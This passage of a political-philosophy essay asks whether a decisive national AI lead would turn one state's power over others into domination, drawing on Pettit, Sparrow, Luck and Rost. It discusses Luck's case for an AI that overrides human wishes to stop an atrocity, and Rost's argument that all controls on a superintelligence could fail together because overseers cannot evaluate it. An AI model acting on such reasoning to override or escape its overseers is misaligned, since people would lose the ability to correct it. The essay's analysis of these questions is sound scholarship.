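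If the distinction carries over to states, most states today are dominated in particular choices. The United States can close its market to them or withdraw an AI model, and they can do little about it. A decisive AI lead would give its holder the same power over their basic choices. That would still be an increase in scope, but it would cross a line that republican theorists already draw for individuals. A few states are already dominated in their basic choices, as Iraq was in 2003.

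Pettit's hope that peoples will organise to police the international order gives another reason to think the difference is more than one of scope. States can still work towards such policing because they can withhold trade and form alliances, and they often have their own armies. A decisive AI lead would take away these means of reform and the protection they now provide.

### Is the present hegemon really checked?

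A sceptic can say that resistance from other states never mattered much. No government fought on Iraq's side in 2003, the allies could only complain when they lost access to two AI models in June 2026, and Spain's refusal to let its bases be used did not stop the war on Iran. On this view, AI would remove little real protection.

The sceptic is largely right about the weakest and most isolated states. A state whose deterrent is already only 5 cannot protect a harbour worth 10, so the harbour is no less protected if the deterrent falls to 0.5. Iraq still mattered to the United States after its defeat, because the occupation became so costly that the new Iraqi government could insist on an American withdrawal. But the argument for a difference in kind fits Denmark, Japan or Brazil better than it fits Iraq in 2003.

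This scepticism is hard to use in defence of an AI leader. If today's checks are too weak to make domination tolerable, the present order is also unjust and cannot serve as a precedent. If they are strong enough, their loss matters. The only other option is to argue that present domination would be tolerable without any checks, but someone defending a kindly Roman master would have to say the same about his power over his slave.

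Another sceptic thinks some checks cannot be removed, because submarines can hide, conquered people can refuse to cooperate, and an invading army still has to land somewhere. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if the first project to build AI that can do nearly everything people can went on to build something far more capable. It suggests that other governments could preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding components needed to make chips, until they got a copy of the AI. But the note, which its publisher describes as work in progress, also describes a scenario in which the project automates more than 99 per cent of the economy and disarms every other military power without bloodshed.

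If enough checks survive, nobody will gain a decisive lead, and the five-step argument, though correct, will describe a situation that never arises. But a check can survive and still be useless, because it protects a state only against demands that it makes harder to enforce. The difficulty of occupying a country would not deter a leading state that mainly wanted obedience on a few matters.

### Friendly masters

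Even a well-meaning leader might not make the loss of these checks harmless. Philosophers have debated a similar question about superintelligent machines. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had gained control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Much later work has tried to make sure that such machines would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that friendliness would not solve the problem. People would be like a pet whose kind owner gives it the run of the house but can take that away at any time.

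Sparrow considers a machine that asks people what they want and acts only on their answers. He replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must listen to its citizens' reasons and lose its power if it fails to convince them. He thinks the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. For him, people would be free only if the machine were unable to act against them, so a guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not be enough.

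Sparrow is writing about machines ruling humanity, but most of his argument applies to states. It is stronger for states in one respect, because governments change their minds more easily than the machine he imagines. Weaker governments would have to plan for such changes. Sparrow says that people under a friendly machine would find it hard to make plans while worrying how it would respond, and weaker governments would have the same difficulty with a dominant state.

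The argument is also weaker for a leading state than for Sparrow's machine, because a state consists of people whom others can understand, embarrass and sometimes persuade, and it may have voters. But these restraints give the weaker states no means of their own to stop an abuse.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning also applies to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could interfere whenever he chose and whom people could not remove. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. People who would welcome such a God have to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible.

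Luck compares two futures. In both, friendly AI makes humanity rich, decadent and frightened, and people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human wishes, so the massacre goes ahead. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck prefers the second, although the AI dominates humanity there. He thinks people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while a good and wise agent can still stop them from doing something terrible. He applies the same reasoning to a rogue nation that others could stop from committing an atrocity only by interfering in ways it does not control.

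Luck is right that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters. The checks that protect Denmark also protect North Korea's government, and an unchecked hegemon could end some massacres that nobody can stop now. The benefits of domination may therefore sometimes outweigh its harm, but the harm remains. His example also depends on an agent that reliably knows when interference is right. He is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be such an agent, and a national government is much less likely to be one, because it has industries to protect and elections to win.

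Some critics of republicanism think a hegemon's character should count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children. The white children seem much better off, and perhaps he dominates only the black ones. Similarly, many Europeans long assumed that the United States would threaten only hostile dictatorships, but in January 2026 it threatened eight allies with tariffs. States can learn something about their risks from a hegemon's past behaviour, but that does not give them a way to respond when the behaviour changes.

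Pettit traces a related disagreement with Kolodny to their different views of what is wrong with unequal power. Kolodny objects to one person ranking as another's inferior, and by his account the stronger person can prevent this by refusing to use or welcome the power. Pettit illustrates the difference with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed to Nora and perhaps to regret the power the law gave him. Pettit thinks Nora would still have a complaint. If Kolodny's view carries over to states, someone who holds it can worry much less about a modest and generous hegemon. Besides behaving well, though, the hegemon would have to avoid enjoying its position, accepting gifts meant to placate it, or inspiring gratitude for its restraint.

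### Power that people share

Citizens already live under a power they cannot resist. Pettit reports Kolodny's point that a state reaches into most parts of life and faces few limits on what it can do to people, and that hardly anyone can escape living under some state. Yet most people find a decent state tolerable. If so, a power isn't intolerable merely because people can't make it suffer for what it does.

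The usual answer is that citizens share control of their state. Suppose a government builds a prison next to someone's house. Under Pettit's "tough-luck" test, if citizens have a fair and effective share in controlling public decisions, that person has good reason to see the result as bad luck rather than the work of officials who are hostile or indifferent to people like them. Kolodny sets similar conditions, including an equal opportunity to influence decisions and officials who answer to citizens.

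A hegemon gives foreigners no real share in controlling its power over them, as the June order showed. The second step of the argument should therefore become the claim that domination is tolerable only while weaker states can do the hegemon serious harm or have a real share in that control.

That change gives a leader a possible way out, which is to share control of its AI. Forethought favours a project run by several democracies over one run by a single country, if the project might turn into a world government. It proposes fixed, weighted votes for members. With one vote per person, a country could win control by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. One vote per country would give about a hundred small countries each at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible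 promises that it would not violate their sovereignty.

The members of such a project would not be in the position of Denmark facing Washington, but each would still need some way to enforce its vote. If one member physically controlled the data centres and the weapons, the others would again be relying on a promise, this time that their votes would be honoured. Sparrow's point about overthrow applies here too. Constitutions restrain governments partly because soldiers, officials and ordinary people might refuse to obey an illegal order, and obedient machines would remove much of this check.

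Sharing power more widely within the project would leave states outside it no better off. Forethought argues that widening representation from one ruler to a hundred million people increases it by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to count how many people's values would shape the future, but a poor way to judge domination, because the billions left out would have no control at all. An Indonesian would be no less dominated if three hundred million foreigners shared power over Indonesia than if one held it.

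### A gap in intelligence

So far the leader's advantage has been a matter of soldiers, money and machines, which earlier hegemons also had. A large gap in intelligence might be a difference of kind. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of good government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can contest a decision only if they can tell that something is wrong with it.

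Rost compares existing institutions with an imagined superintelligence that has a limited role in government. A central bank knows more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee it, but the gap is modest. Even if the bank explains itself badly, it still has to answer a committee's questions, and the government can replace its governor, so one control can make up for weakness in another. With a superintelligence, overseers might not understand its explanations, judge its answers or design a penalty that it couldn't avoid. All the controls would fail together because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what they oversee. Rost concludes that the change is "not really a matter of each dimension becoming harder in degree".

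Several controls are much more likely to fail together if they share a cause of failure. Suppose each of four controls has a one-in-five chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is one in 625. If a single cause makes them all fail, the chance is one in five, even though each control is just as reliable on its own.

The checks on a hegemon may have a shared cause of this sort. Coalitions, trade threats and nuclear deterrence all work better when governments can tell what the leader is doing and what its offers involve. Chu's king at least found out that Qin had cheated him, but a government bargaining with a state that had far better AI might sign a treaty whose effects it could not foresee and never find out that it had been cheated. Pettit counts misrepresenting a person's options as interference, so such deception would be interference that the victim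 could not protest against.

This comparison needs care because Rost is writing about an AI that governs people, not a state that uses AI, and treats the line between modest and radical gaps as gradual. The gap becomes radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the controls working. Rost also says that governments have always delegated to better-informed agents, so the challenge is not entirely new in kind.

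More importantly, other states would have AI too. A foreign ministry with a model seven months behind the leader's could use it to look for traps in a treaty, and spotting a trap may be easier than devising one. Rost separates opacity, which better tools might fix, from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it. A follower's AI could help with opacity and perhaps with some of the reasoning that people can't follow. The difference in kind would arise only if the leader's systems surpassed the followers' best systems as well as their diplomats, or if the leader could cut the followers off from any AI good enough to help.

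If that happened, the republican remedy would be hard to apply. When an institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it, for example by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost points out that there is no institution to reform when the domination comes from the gap itself. Between states, though, the gap has a more ordinary remedy than between people and a superintelligence, because the leading state could share the technology.

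### Does the lead have to be permanent?

Republican theorists disagree about whether a brief power counts as domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gädeke's example of a man who has escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaver. For a moment he can do what he likes to the slaver, but Gädeke calls this merely an opportunistic capacity, because society still ranks the slaver above him. Pettit thinks a mugger does dominate the victim while the chance lasts. If Pettit is right, a state with a decisive lead for one year dominates the others for that year. Gädeke's view would require something more settled, such as institutions and habits under which other states were treated as inferiors.

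In the model, the permanence of the lead matters because other states may be able to punish the leader later. Suppose the leader can take the harbour while nobody can resist, but expects that the other states may recover and inflict the full loss of 40. If it puts the chance of recovery at a half, its expected loss is 20 and it leaves the harbour alone. If it puts the chance at a tenth, its expected loss is 4 and it takes the harbour. So a lead that everyone expects to end soon still leaves the leader constrained, and it falls short of a world in which weaker states can inflict no loss that matters. This protection is weaker when the leader's politicians expect to leave office before the punishment comes.

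Rome relied on something like this when it appointed a dictator in an emergency, with sweeping powers for at most six months. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A dictator would soon be an ordinary citizen again, among people who could punish him or ruin his reputation. In the twentieth century, by contrast, governments often kept emergency powers long after the emergency, because the means of ending them were weaker than those for granting them.

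A decisive AI lead would make that problem worse, since the leader could use a temporary advantage to prevent the others from recovering. It could demand anything of them, including that they dismantle their data centres, give up their best engineers or accept permanent inspections. Forethought proposes that an international AI project should start under an interim agreement, which its members would have to renegotiate after some years, as happened with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. That is sensible if the members can still enforce the deadline, but a project that had become a world government could refuse to renegotiate.

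The claim that the difference is one of kind can therefore hold even if the lead eventually ends, provided the leader has no reason to fear losing it, either because it doubts this will happen or because it can postpone the loss. A permanent lead would do much more harm, since people born centuries later would live under a power that their ancestors had no chance to refuse.
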